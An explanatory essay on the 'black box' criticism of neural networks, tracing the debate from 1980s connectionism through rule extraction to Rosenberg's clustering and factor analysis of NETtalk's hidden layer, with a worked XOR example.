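# The black box criticism of neural networks, and whether statistical analysis of hidden layers answers it

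## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units, with a number attached to every connection between them. Such networks recognise images and, as large language models, write text. A training program adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good enough, without anyone writing down rules for the task. The resulting list of numbers works but does not by itself explain how, which is why critics have called neural networks black boxes since the 1980s. Since about the same time, others have replied that the activity inside a network is only data, which statisticians already know how to describe. How well this reply answers the criticism depends largely on which of two meanings of "black box" is intended.

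### Units, weights and layers

A single unit only multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for those inputs. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87. The simplest fixed function, and perhaps the most common, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), where z is the total. It leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so with a ReLU this unit's activation would be 0.87.

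A neural network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input, the output layer produces the result, and any layer in between is a hidden layer. According to LibreTexts' *The architecture of neural networks*, "hidden" means nothing more than "not an input or an output". Hidden units differ from output units in one way that matters for the dispute, and the difference comes from how training works.

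Training starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives one classic rule for changing a weight that leads into an output unit. The change is the product of a small learning rate, the incoming activation, and the difference between the desired activation and the actual one (desired minus actual). If the rate is 0.1, the incoming activation is 1, and the unit produces 0.2 when it should produce 1, the weight goes up by 0.08. The program repeats this for every weight and every example, many times.

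That rule needs a desired value, and hidden units don't have one. Backpropagation, the method that made hidden layers trainable in the 1980s, works backwards from the errors at the output instead. It calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error and adjusts the weights leading into that unit accordingly. The designer chooses the number of hidden units and what the whole network should achieve, but not what each hidden unit should stand for, so if a unit comes to stand for something, somebody has to find out what it is after training.

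### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, each either off (0) or on (1), and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is on. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single threshold unit cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The four combinations of input values form the corners of a square. The two that should give 1 are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the two that should give 0.

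Two hidden units are enough to get around the problem. The following solution, which Jurafsky and Martin take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses ReLUs:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

(In their version the output unit is a ReLU too, which makes no difference, since y is never negative for these inputs.) There are only four possible inputs, so one can write out everything the network ever does:

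| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every number in this network is visible, and it is also easy to explain why the network works. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero unless both are on. The output equals the count, except when both inputs are on, in which case the second unit subtracts 2 and the output is zero. With this explanation, a reader can predict the effect of changing the network. For example, removing the second hidden unit would make the output 2 when both inputs are on.

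The two middle columns form the network's activation matrix, a table with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. Its rows are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Larger networks have activation matrices of the same form. Running 10,000 sentences through a network and recording one hidden layer of 1,000 units once per sentence produces a table of ten million numbers. All the statistical methods in the dispute analyze tables of this kind.

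The XOR network is a teaching example with hand-picked weights. Its nine adjustable numbers are six weights and three biases, two of which are zero. Language models have far more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the newer draft of the same textbook, give a range from under a billion to many trillions. One of their examples, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion, all set by training.

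### Closed to inspection, or not understood

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods for AI, distinguishes two meanings of "black box". Writers on machine learning often call a neural network a black box because nobody completely understands its internal operations. The survey uses the term only for a model whose users can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot access the architecture or weights.

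People who call a system a black box may be making either of two complaints. One is that the system is closed to inspection, meaning an observer cannot see its inner parts. The other is that it is not understood, meaning nobody can say why it does what it does, even though every part is open to view.

A system can be secret without being too complicated to understand, and the reverse is also possible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes much the same distinction, between functions that are proprietary and functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. Rudin's example of a model that is probably secret without being complicated is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts about as well. An open-weight language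 model, whose maker releases all the weights, is complicated without being secret. Anyone with suitable hardware can print any number in it, but the numbers explain very little.

A network is therefore never closed to inspection for someone who holds its weights. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on how to certify machine-learning systems, points out that such a person can trace every internal state and every computation down to the single bit. Whether that access makes a network transparent is a separate question. The user of a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers and answers through a web page or a programming interface, sees only its inputs and outputs. To be certain of the model's behaviour from outside, the user would have to try every possible input. The XOR network has four possible input combinations, a network with twenty on-off inputs has more than a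 million, and nobody could work through all the texts that a language model accepts.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access, which includes the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between, such as letting an auditor see some activations but not the weights. Any statistical study of a hidden layer needs at least some of the activations, because it starts from the activation matrix.

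Restrictions on access make a network opaque to some people but not others. Opacity from complexity does not vary between people in the same way, and Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, observe that it affects all users equally. An engineer at the company that trained a hosted model can read all its activations, but may be no better able than a customer to say why it gave a particular answer. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, also lists technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, alongside secrecy and the scale and character of machine learning. Technical illiteracy is a real barrier for many people, but a programming course can remove it.

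Statistical analysis looks promising as a reply to the lack of understanding, but it can't help people without access to the network's activations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the basic method as treating the activations for each input as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, then finding which points lie close together. In the XOR network, the two inputs that should give the answer 1 share the point (1, 0), and a straight line can separate them from the rest. For a larger network, clustering can group inputs that produce similar activations, and factor analysis can look for a few underlying quantities that explain the activations of many units. Regression can test whether activations predict some property of the input, and Fourier analysis can pick out repeating patterns. The same encyclopedia entry gives a reason to study activations instead of individual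 weights. Networks that start training from different random weights often end up with very different connections but divide up their hidden space in similar ways.

The strong form of the claim is that statistical analysis of hidden activations removes this kind of opacity, leaving a trained network no more mysterious than any other complicated source of data.

### What an answer would have to show

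The XOR network also shows how a description can be correct but inadequate. A full answer to the criticism would have to settle five questions.

One question is what information the hidden layer contains. Researchers call a piece of information decodable if a simple statistical model, called a probe, can predict it from the activations. In the XOR network, whether both inputs are on is decodable, since h2 is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. When only one input is on, no method can decode which one it is, because both cases produce the same activations, (1, 0).

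A hidden layer can also contain information that doesn't affect the output. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit that copies x1, and gives its connection to the output a weight of zero. A probe can now tell perfectly which input is on, but the output is the same as before for every input. So an answer has to establish whether the network uses what a probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of attempts to work out how networks compute what they do, says that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. The direct test is an intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation while the network runs and observes the output. Setting h2 to zero when both inputs are on changes y from 0 to 2, while setting the third unit to any value leaves y unchanged.

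A different network can produce the same outputs by another method. Suppose a network has two hidden units, max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), and outputs their sum. Like the original, it gives 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, but it compares the inputs instead of counting them, and its hidden layer preserves which one was on. Nobody could tell the two networks apart from their outputs on the four input combinations. This is a practical problem for users who can only query a model. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* describes one technique for them, which is to train a substitute on the model's outputs and inspect the substitute instead, but the substitute may produce those outputs by a different method. Rudin similarly argues that an explanation that reproduces a model's predictions almost exactly might rely on completely different features of the input.

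Seeing the activations rules out many rival explanations, but not necessarily all of them. The values in the h2 column (0, 0, 0, 1) fit a unit that adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. They fit a unit that multiplies the inputs equally well. Setting both inputs to one half would distinguish the two, since the first unit would give 0 and the second a quarter, but the four-row table does not include that case. An explanation is identifiable when the available evidence fits it and no rival. Choosing between explanations is trivial when the weights of such a small network are available, but much harder when the explanation is a summary of millions of activations.

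An explanation must also cover the behaviour that somebody wants explained. "The output is 1 whenever any input is on" correctly describes the XOR network for three of the four input combinations, but fails on the only one that distinguishes "exactly one" from "at least one". An explanation can therefore match the network on most inputs and still miss the behaviour in question. Rudin remarks that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time and users cannot tell when, they have little reason to trust it in any case. How much this matters depends on the purpose. An account of how a language model handles plurals may be good without explaining why the model gave a dangerous answer to a medical question.

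Finally, a person has to be able to follow the account, which conflicts with the demand for coverage. The full list of weights covers every behaviour of a network, and as Rudin points out, a completely faithful explanation of a model would equal the model. A reader can hold the whole calculation in mind when it uses nine numbers. But an explanation of a network with 405 billion has to leave nearly all of them out, and whoever offers it needs to argue that the omitted detail makes no difference to the behaviour in question.

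## Where did the criticism come from, and how was it first answered?

The phrase "black box" is older than machine learning. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), a history of explainable AI, cites the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who thought a scientific theory could pass through three stages. It starts as a black box, whose inner workings nobody can see, becomes a gray box when scientists can make out some of its structure, and finally becomes a glass box.

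It is not clear who first called neural networks black boxes. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, wrote that networks appear as "black boxes" because they cannot explain their decisions, and counted this among their main drawbacks. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, called it one of the major criticisms of the technology. Neither presented the idea as new, so the usage is probably older than 1994.

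Researchers of the period could read every weight in their networks, but they complained that nobody understood how the networks worked. This mattered to psychologists and neuroscientists because they wanted to use networks to explain something about minds and brains, and to engineers because they wanted justifications for the networks' decisions.

### Models that work without explaining

In the 1980s, psychologists began training neural networks to do things that people do, such as reading aloud, and presenting them as models of the mind. This approach is called connectionism. McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that these networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories.

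Psychologists had used computer simulations for decades, but in an ordinary simulation the psychologist has a theory and writes a program that follows it. If the program can do the task, the theory is at least a candidate. When backpropagation sets the weights, the psychologist knows that the network can do the task but not how, and so does not know which theory its success supports.

Coltheart gives a good example in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*. English readers can pronounce both exception words with misleading spellings, such as "yacht", and invented words they have never seen, such as "slint". The dual-route theory holds that they look up exception words in a mental dictionary and work out invented words from spelling rules. In 1989, Seidenberg and McClelland trained a network that, they said, used a single process for all words, without a dictionary or rules. Plaut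 and McClelland, who built a successor in 1993, saw that their own network might have two routes after all, because some hidden units could have come to handle the exceptions during training while the rest handled general patterns.

The modellers looked for hidden units dedicated to exception words and found none. Coltheart objected that the network had only 100 hidden units, so it could not have given each of the about 700 exceptions in its training list of about 3,000 words a unit of its own. The choice of 100 was arbitrary, he argued, and the result might have been different with more. Coltheart distinguished the network architecture, which the modellers choose, from the functional architecture, which is how the trained network does the task. Psychologists want to know the functional architecture, but it can be very hard to discover in large networks. Coltheart therefore preferred models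 whose connections a psychologist sets by hand.

The neuroscientist David Robinson (1992) observed in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* that engineers use networks to control systems too complex for conventional methods, and that examining the hidden units one by one would defeat the purpose, because most of what they found would be impossible to interpret. Neurophysiologists spend their careers doing much the same thing when they record from single neurons. Robinson thought hidden units contain only "bits and scraps of signals", which give little idea of what the network is for. Starting from the overall function does not help much either, because an elegant equation for the whole system is a poor guide to what an electrode will record inside it.

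Robinson's examples were simple networks for controlling eye movements. In an earlier conference paper, Robinson had written that this system is simple enough for researchers to work out how single units relate to the whole, but feared that in a more complicated system they would learn little from single units about what the system does, let alone how. Robinson worded this extrapolation cautiously, but concluded more firmly that explaining a real network cell by cell is futile, and that people may have to be content with understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation. This counts against reading units one at a time, but if anything it favours clustering and factor analysis, which use all the columns of the activation matrix together.

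### What is unit 123 for?

The psychologist Christopher Green gave the scientific complaint its most detailed form in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998), which began with the role of unobservable entities in other theories. Mendel could not see genes, but each gene in the theory accounted for a particular trait, and that was a reason to believe in it. Psychologists' theories of memory likewise include a short-term store and a long-term store, each with its own function. A modeller can also justify including a rule for attaching nouns in a rule-based model of grammar, because the model would produce ungrammatical sentences without it.

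Green argued that every unit and every connection in a network is a theoretical entity of this kind. But if somebody asks why the network has a unit 123, the answer is probably "No reason in particular", because the network would probably work just as well without it. If a network with 326 units predicts human behaviour correctly, nobody would infer that exactly 326 units govern the behaviour in people, since 325 or 350 might have done equally well. The modeller could make the weaker claim that some network of this general type is involved, but Green thought this too vague to be worth much, because hardly any experiment could refute it.

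Green then imagined a historian who trains a network to predict the outcome of political uprisings. The inputs describe conditions such as the economy and public morale, the outputs are results such as revolution or defeat, and in between are 72 hidden units. The network gets its cases right, but the historian has not learned much about revolutions and can only say that the 72 units hold "a distributed representation" of the situation, meaning that the information is spread over all of them. Green argued that a simulation adds to knowledge only if someone can interpret its internal activity.

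Modellers could avoid this problem by treating the units as literal models of neurons. Green allowed this, but pointed out that their models would then have to fit what biologists know about neurons. For instance, a unit in a network typically excites some of its neighbours and inhibits others, but few neurons in the mammalian brain do both.

The argument depends on the factual claim that hidden units have no particular jobs, which is not true of every network. In the XOR network, the second hidden unit has an obvious job, and removing it causes exactly one predictable error. Larger trained networks have to be examined to find out whether they are like this. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, made a stronger claim, calling units and connections "strictly speaking, uninterpretable". Green's example was LOGINET2, a network he had trained on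 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic, which then got the other 20% right. Green held that nobody could describe the activity of its hidden layer in logical terms. By then, however, other researchers had analysed a different logic network and reported that they could do this.

### Replies from the modellers

Some replies to Green accepted much of the criticism. Grainger and Jacobs (1998), in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, agreed that networks with distributed hidden representations are opaque, and recommended "localist" networks instead, in which every unit has a clear meaning, such as a letter or a word. This defends connectionism as a programme in psychology but doesn't answer the criticism of the networks that people were calling black boxes.

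Grainger and Jacobs also noted that models tend to become less transparent as they become more complex. Modellers call a stronger version of this Bonini's paradox, after the business researcher Charles Bonini. The more completely a model reproduces a complicated system, the harder the model is to understand, and a model as complex as the system is just as hard to understand. On this view, a psychologist who trains a realistic network has replaced one system they don't understand with another.

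Swapping a brain for a network is still useful, because the network is much easier to study. A researcher can record every unit's response to every input, remove any unit, and run the same network again. In addition, the paradox concerns the model as a whole and does not rule out a shorter description of it.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, thought that Green had misidentified the theory. It consists of claims about more abstract properties, which many different networks can share. Scientists use models to develop and test these claims, so no single unit needs a justification. Goldsmith's example was work by Plaut and Shallice on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse words that look alike and also words with related meanings. An earlier network had made the same mixture of errors. Plaut and Shallice varied the number of units, the layers,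 the connections, the training procedure and the method of evaluation, and the mixture of errors hardly changed. All the versions shared the property that mattered, which was that their units had learned to settle into stable patterns of activity, called attractors, corresponding to the meanings of familiar words.

This answers the question about 326 units well. The exact number is not part of the theory, and Plaut and Shallice had tried other numbers, so they had evidence for leaving it out. The claim about attractors could also have turned out false, which addresses the worry about vagueness. But establishing that claim took a series of networks, and Goldsmith admitted that much more work of this kind remained.

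Mark Seidenberg had defended connectionism on more general grounds in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). As Goldsmith explains, Seidenberg borrowed from Chomsky a distinction between descriptive theories, which summarise the findings about a particular task and predict new ones, and explanatory theories, which derive the findings from a few independently supported principles. Green was asking for a descriptive theory, with a term for each part of the phenomenon. Connectionism could offer an explanatory one, because the same principles of learning and processing apply to many tasks.

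Coltheart's objection applies directly to one of Seidenberg's own examples of a theoretical claim, that a single process handles regular words, exceptions and invented words. General principles of learning do not settle whether a particular trained network has one route or two, so somebody has to analyse the network to find out.

Stephen Hanson and David Burr had already argued for doing so. In *What connectionist models learn* (1990), they analysed several large networks and proposed that such models are especially valuable because they let researchers study how learning and representation affect each other. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in a commentary titled *Problems of extension, representation and computational irreducibility* (1990), found many of their details useful but their concept of representation vague. He wanted a formal theory of the structural match that must hold between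 a network and the thing it represents. Without a theory like this, researchers can find a pattern in an activation matrix and still disagree about whether it represents anything.

Michael Dawson, István Berkeley and their colleagues made the most direct attempt to show that Green's premise was wrong. Their procedure, which Berkeley describes in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, is to train a network, freeze its weights and record its activation matrix for all training examples. In 1995 they applied it to a network that judged whether simple logical arguments were valid. This required distinguishing arguments built around "if" from arguments built around "or". Berkeley reports in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that the analysis found the network had learned to do so, and had developed "rules" that were in many cases close to the textbook rules of natural deduction.

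So at least one trained hidden layer has a logical description, which refutes the claim that hidden units are uninterpretable in principle. The case was favourable, though, because logicians already understood the task and the method works only with "value units", whose response peaks at a particular total input instead of rising steadily with it. Berkeley, citing McCloskey, also conceded that finding out which properties hidden units detect was still "a controversial and problematic issue".

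Even a correct interpretation of a network might not apply to people. Berkeley points out that pocket calculators multiply by a different method from the one children learn at school, although both give the same answers. Berkeley suggests that if every network that learned a task detected the same properties, psychologists would have a reason to test whether people detect them too.

### Decisions without reasons

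Engineers need to know when a network will fail, even if they don't need it to be a theory of anything. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which Davide Castelvecchi wrote for *Nature* in October 2016 and *Scientific American* also published, describes how Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1991. Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee using camera images. He would drive for a few minutes while the network learned from his steering, then let it take over. This seemed to work until the Humvee swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

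He found the reason by testing how the network responded to many different images. He could not simply look up what it had learned, because the information was spread over its connections. The network had been using the grass at the side of the road to tell which way the road went, and this no longer worked at the bridge. On most roads, steering by the grass and steering by the road produce the same driving, so good driving on those roads could not have shown which one the network was using.

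The mathematician A. K. Dewdney made a more general attack in a 1997 book about bad science. Dewdney wrote that the numbers in a trained network would probably form an "opaque, unreadable table" with no scientific value. The technology writer Roger Bridgman replied that most people who build networks are trying to be good engineers, and that an unreadable table is well worth having if a useful machine can read it. This seems right as a reply to Dewdney, who was judging networks as science, but it is a weaker answer to the problem Pomerleau faced, where the network was useful until the Humvee came to a bridge. People who can't read the table have to discover such failures by experiment, which is sometimes dangerous.

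### Turning a network into rules

Another response was to make the table readable. Expert systems, an older kind of AI, used explicit if-then rules that users could check, and several groups tried to extract similar rules from trained networks. Baron describes Gallant's medical diagnosis system, in which units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments. Each unit could be true (+1), false (−1) or unknown (0). The system could produce a rule to justify a conclusion it had reached. It listed the inputs that supported the conclusion, from the largest weight to the smallest, and added them to the rule in that order until the remaining inputs could no longer change the result.

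Suppose four inputs support a conclusion, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The largest is not enough by itself, because the other three could add up to 6 in the opposite direction. The two largest add up to 7, and the other two could subtract at most 3, so the rule needs only two conditions. If the first two inputs have their present values, the conclusion follows whatever the others are.

Doctors judged Gallant's rules reasonable, but there were many of them and not all were pertinent. Gallant therefore recommended the system as a tool for people who build expert systems, not as a replacement for them. The system had the unusual advantage that its designer had decided in advance what each unit stood for, apart from a few extra units, so the rules came out in medical vocabulary.

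A method by Saito and Nakano, also in Baron's survey, extracts rules without interpreting the hidden units. It starts with an example for which the network correctly answers "yes", and changes one input at a time to find how far each can move before the answer becomes "no". The resulting ranges form a rule: if the first input is between these two values, and the second between those two, the answer is "yes". The method then excludes from the rule any known "no" examples that fall within those ranges, and starts again from a "yes" example that no rule covers yet.

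Boxes are easy to read but often fit badly. If the inputs a network classifies as "yes" form a triangle, a few boxes give only a rough approximation, and a closer one needs more and more boxes, which makes the rules harder to read. A system called RuleNet avoided this problem by restricting the weights during training so that they would always translate into rules. In simulations it recovered exactly as many rules as the researchers had used to generate the data, but this doesn't help anyone who already has an ordinary trained network.

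Benítez and colleagues aimed for a translation with no loss at all. They proved that a certain class of networks is equal to a class of fuzzy rule systems. In fuzzy logic a condition such as "the room is warm" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A hidden unit of the kind common at the time also produces a number between 0 and 1, by applying the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to its total z. But the unit adds its inputs together first, whereas a rule has separate conditions. Benítez and colleagues therefore defined a new logical operator that combines the separate degrees of truth into the value that the unit would have produced. If p = σ(a) and q = σ(b), the combination is

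σ(a + b) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Two conditions that are each 0.9 true combine to give about 0.99, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 cancel out to give 0.5. Combining conditions this way turns each hidden unit into a rule with one condition per input, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the rules. Benítez and colleagues claimed that with this interpretation, networks would "no longer be seen as black boxes".

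That conclusion also assumes that people can read the rules. A network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units would become 1,000 rules with 1,000 conditions each. That is a million conditions, one for every weight between the two layers. If the inputs are pixels, each condition is about the brightness of one pixel. The new operator is also neither "and" nor "or", so anyone who reads the rules as ordinary sentences will misread them. The proof shows that the rules match the network on every possible input, which the methods of Gallant and of Saito and Nakano could not guarantee for a whole network, but it does not make the network any smaller. The rules might help with a network that has only a few units and meaningful inputs, but such a network is not very hard to understand without them.

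### The complaint returns with deep learning

In 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton used deep learning to far surpass every other approach in a competition to classify photographs from a database of 1.2 million. Deep learning trains networks with many hidden layers on very large amounts of data. Companies and scientists soon adopted it widely. By the time of Castelvecchi's article, the networks were far larger than Pomerleau's, and the black-box problem had become harder and more urgent.

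People were still making both of the older complaints. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, told Castelvecchi that a scientist is not satisfied with telling cats from dogs and wants to be able to state the difference. Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that the law in many countries requires banks to give a reason for refusing a loan. An example from the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi combines the two complaints. Suppose a network trained on old mammograms to predict which women will develop breast cancer flags a woman whose tissue looks healthy. It may have detected a real sign of cancer unknown to medicine, but she would have to decide about surgery without knowing what the sign was.

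New evidence also suggested that accurate networks could be working in unexpected ways. In 2014 Jeff Clune's team produced images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people, but that networks classified as familiar objects. One network might label wiggly lines as a starfish, or black and yellow stripes as a school bus. The same images often worked on networks trained on different data, so the effect was not limited to one training run. As with Pomerleau's grass, a network had learned something that usually accompanies the right answer, and ordinary test photographs did not show the difference between the two.

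Scientific American also quotes people who thought the complaint overblown. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, said that everybody trusts their own brain without knowing how it works. But people have a lifetime's experience of the brain's mistakes, and few would have predicted the starfish mistake. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat raised a more serious possibility, that some knowledge cannot be put into words at all. An experienced doctor can give some reasons for a diagnosis, but becoming a good doctor still takes twenty years because the information is not all in books. Researchers who took this view thought that phenomena such as the weather might have no simple description. If so, a network that predicted them well might not have one either, and anyone explaining it would have to choose which parts of its behaviour to leave out.

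## What did the first statistical studies of hidden layers find?

Some early hidden layers were small enough to interpret without statistics. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to name everyone who fit, in this case all of Colin's aunts. The trees contain 104 such facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them. Each person had their own input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike.

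The 24 person units fed six hidden units. Only one person unit was on at a time, so a hidden unit's response to a person depended on a single weight and the unit's bias. Hinton could therefore see what each hidden unit did from a diagram of its 24 weights. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family, although the training facts did not include generations or branches. None of the six encoded sex, which the network did not need because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always a woman. The network got all four withheld facts right in the first training run and three of them in the second.

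Charles Rosenberg had worked with Terrence Sejnowski on NETtalk, a much larger network. He thought reading weights by eye becomes difficult or impossible when a network has hundreds of hidden units and tens of thousands of weights. His paper *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (1987) used two standard statistical methods instead.

### Clustering the sounds of English

NETtalk converts English spelling into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. It receives seven letters at a time and predicts the sound of the middle one, then moves along by one letter. The other six letters provide context, since the same letter can have different sounds, as "c" does in "icy" and "cat". Rosenberg's version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 55 output units. After ten passes through 16,000 dictionary words, it got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the whole words right on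 1,000 words outside its training set.

Rosenberg's later version of NETtalk had a separate output unit for each phoneme. The original, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, had output units for features of articulation, such as the height of the tongue in a vowel. This difference matters for judging the results. Finding tongue height in the original network's hidden layer would be no surprise, because training required it in the output. The later version never received this information.

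Rosenberg switched off learning, ran the 1,000 new words through the network and recorded the hidden activations for every letter. He then averaged the activations for each of 48 phonemes, leaving out the cases that the network got wrong. This left 48 rows of 80 numbers. He calculated the correlation r between every pair of rows, which gave a 48 × 48 table of similarities. The correlation is 1 if two phonemes have the same pattern of high and low activations and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. If the network had given every phoneme an unrelated pattern, the table would have had ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

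Hierarchical clustering turns such a table into a tree. It starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. For example, the XOR network's four activation rows, (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), can be clustered by their distance in the plane. The two identical rows merge first. The row (0, 0), at a distance of 1 from them, joins next, and (2, 1) joins last. For NETtalk, Rosenberg used 1 − r as the distance between two phonemes, and the average distance between members as the distance between two groups. Another common rule, which uses the distance between the two groups' most distant members, gave similar results.

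The highest branch of NETtalk's tree separated vowels from consonants, with two exceptions. The vowels then split into those made with the tongue towards the front of the mouth and those made with it towards the back, and within these groups the high vowels separated from the low ones. The consonants mostly grouped by spelling instead. For example, the first sounds of "test", "thin" and "this" were all in a group of sounds whose spellings often include a "t".

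Sejnowski and Rosenberg had also found a clean split between vowels and consonants, both in the original network and in networks that started from different random weights. But below that split, their tree was almost the reverse of Rosenberg's, with vowels grouped mainly by letter and consonants more by sound. They had averaged the activations for 79 letter-sound pairs rather than for phonemes, and their network had a different output code. Both trees may therefore be accurate, but neither is the only way to describe how NETtalk's hidden layer is organised.

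### From factors to tongue positions

Rosenberg's second method was factor analysis, which he applied to ten vowels. He left out diphthongs, such as the one in "bite", because the tongue moves while a person says them. He treated the vowels as variables and the 80 hidden units as cases.

The analysis starts by finding principal components. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the variables that varies most from case to case. The second varies most among the combinations that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A few components often account for most of the variance, so the analyst usually keeps only those and rotates them, because they can be hard to interpret. Rotation doesn't change the total variance they account for. Rosenberg used varimax, a method for finding a rotation where each variable is strongly related to some factors and hardly at all to the rest.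 The correlation between a variable and a factor is called a loading.

Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. The vowels of "caught", "father" and "bat" had the highest loadings on one factor, and since all three are low vowels, Rosenberg interpreted it as a factor for lowness. The vowels of "boot" and "book" had high loadings on a factor for backness, and those of "beat" and "bit" on one for frontness. The weak vowel at the start of "about" also had a high loading on frontness, although it is a central vowel. Rosenberg noted that analysts generally consider loadings below 0.55 unreliable, and the vowels of "bun" and "bet" had no loadings above that.

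Anyone can give a factor a plausible name after seeing the results, so Rosenberg compared the factors with an independent standard. Linguistics textbooks give each vowel a position, from front to back, and a height. He used linear regression to predict these values from the loadings F1, F2 and F3:

predicted position = b0 + b1·F1 + b2·F2 + b3·F3

Regression chooses the b's that minimize the sum of squared errors. The predicted and textbook values had a correlation of 0.96 for position, and a separate regression for height gave the same correlation.

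These figures are inflated because there were only ten vowels, and a regression can always fit chance patterns in a small sample. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of variance that the regression accounts for, which here equals the square of the correlation. With n cases and k predictors that are unrelated to the outcome, the expected R² is k/(n − 1). For three factors and ten vowels, this is 3/9, or 0.33, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. Rosenberg's correlations of 0.96 give an R² of 0.92, which is much too high to be explained by chance patterns, so the hidden layer did contain a rough map of the vowels.

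The network's mistakes gave some further support. Rosenberg counted how often the network produced each phoneme in place of each other one, and applied the same methods to these counts. Vowels tended to replace vowels, and the vowels it confused tended to be pronounced close together in the mouth. The correlations with position and height were 0.87 and 0.85, but neither quite reached statistical significance. The network made too few mistakes for a strong test, and with the four factors used this time, chance alone would give an R² of 0.44.

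### The same map without a network

It is odd that the network organised vowels by tongue position, since it had no information about the tongue. To find out why, Rosenberg counted how often each of the ten vowels corresponds to each vowel letter in the dictionary. The vowels in "beat" and "bit", made with the tongue high and at the front of the mouth, mostly correspond to "e", "i" or "y". Those in "boot" and "book", made with the tongue high and at the back, are divided almost evenly between "o" and "u".

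He then repeated the factor analysis and regression on these spelling frequencies, without using the network at all:

| Source of the factors | Factors | r for position | r for height | R² expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Confusions | 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Spelling frequencies | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Spelling alone predicted position almost as well as the hidden layer did. It predicted height less well, with an R² of 0.44 compared with the hidden layer's 0.62 (a correlation of 0.79), but the difference is not significant with only ten vowels. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height might take information from several letters at once. If so, a network given only one letter at a time should learn height less well, which could be tested by training one. Until then, the difference in height is the only sign that NETtalk's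 map contains more than the dictionary's.

So the structure in a hidden layer may already be in the data. This is easy to miss because the analysis of the hidden layer was correct, but the pattern it found wasn't evidence that the network had worked out anything beyond the correspondence between sounds and letters. Researchers can check for this easily by running the same analysis on the input data, and they now make a related comparison with null networks, whose learned weights they have randomised. In this case the check also showed that similar vowels in English tend to be spelled in similar ways, which nobody had described before, as far as Rosenberg knew.

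In Hinton's network, by contrast, the input code made every pair of people equally similar, so the hidden units for generation and branch could not have come from overlaps between inputs. Hinton also pointed out that simple correlations between single inputs and single outputs would have given bad answers to the four test questions. The information was only in how the training facts fitted together.

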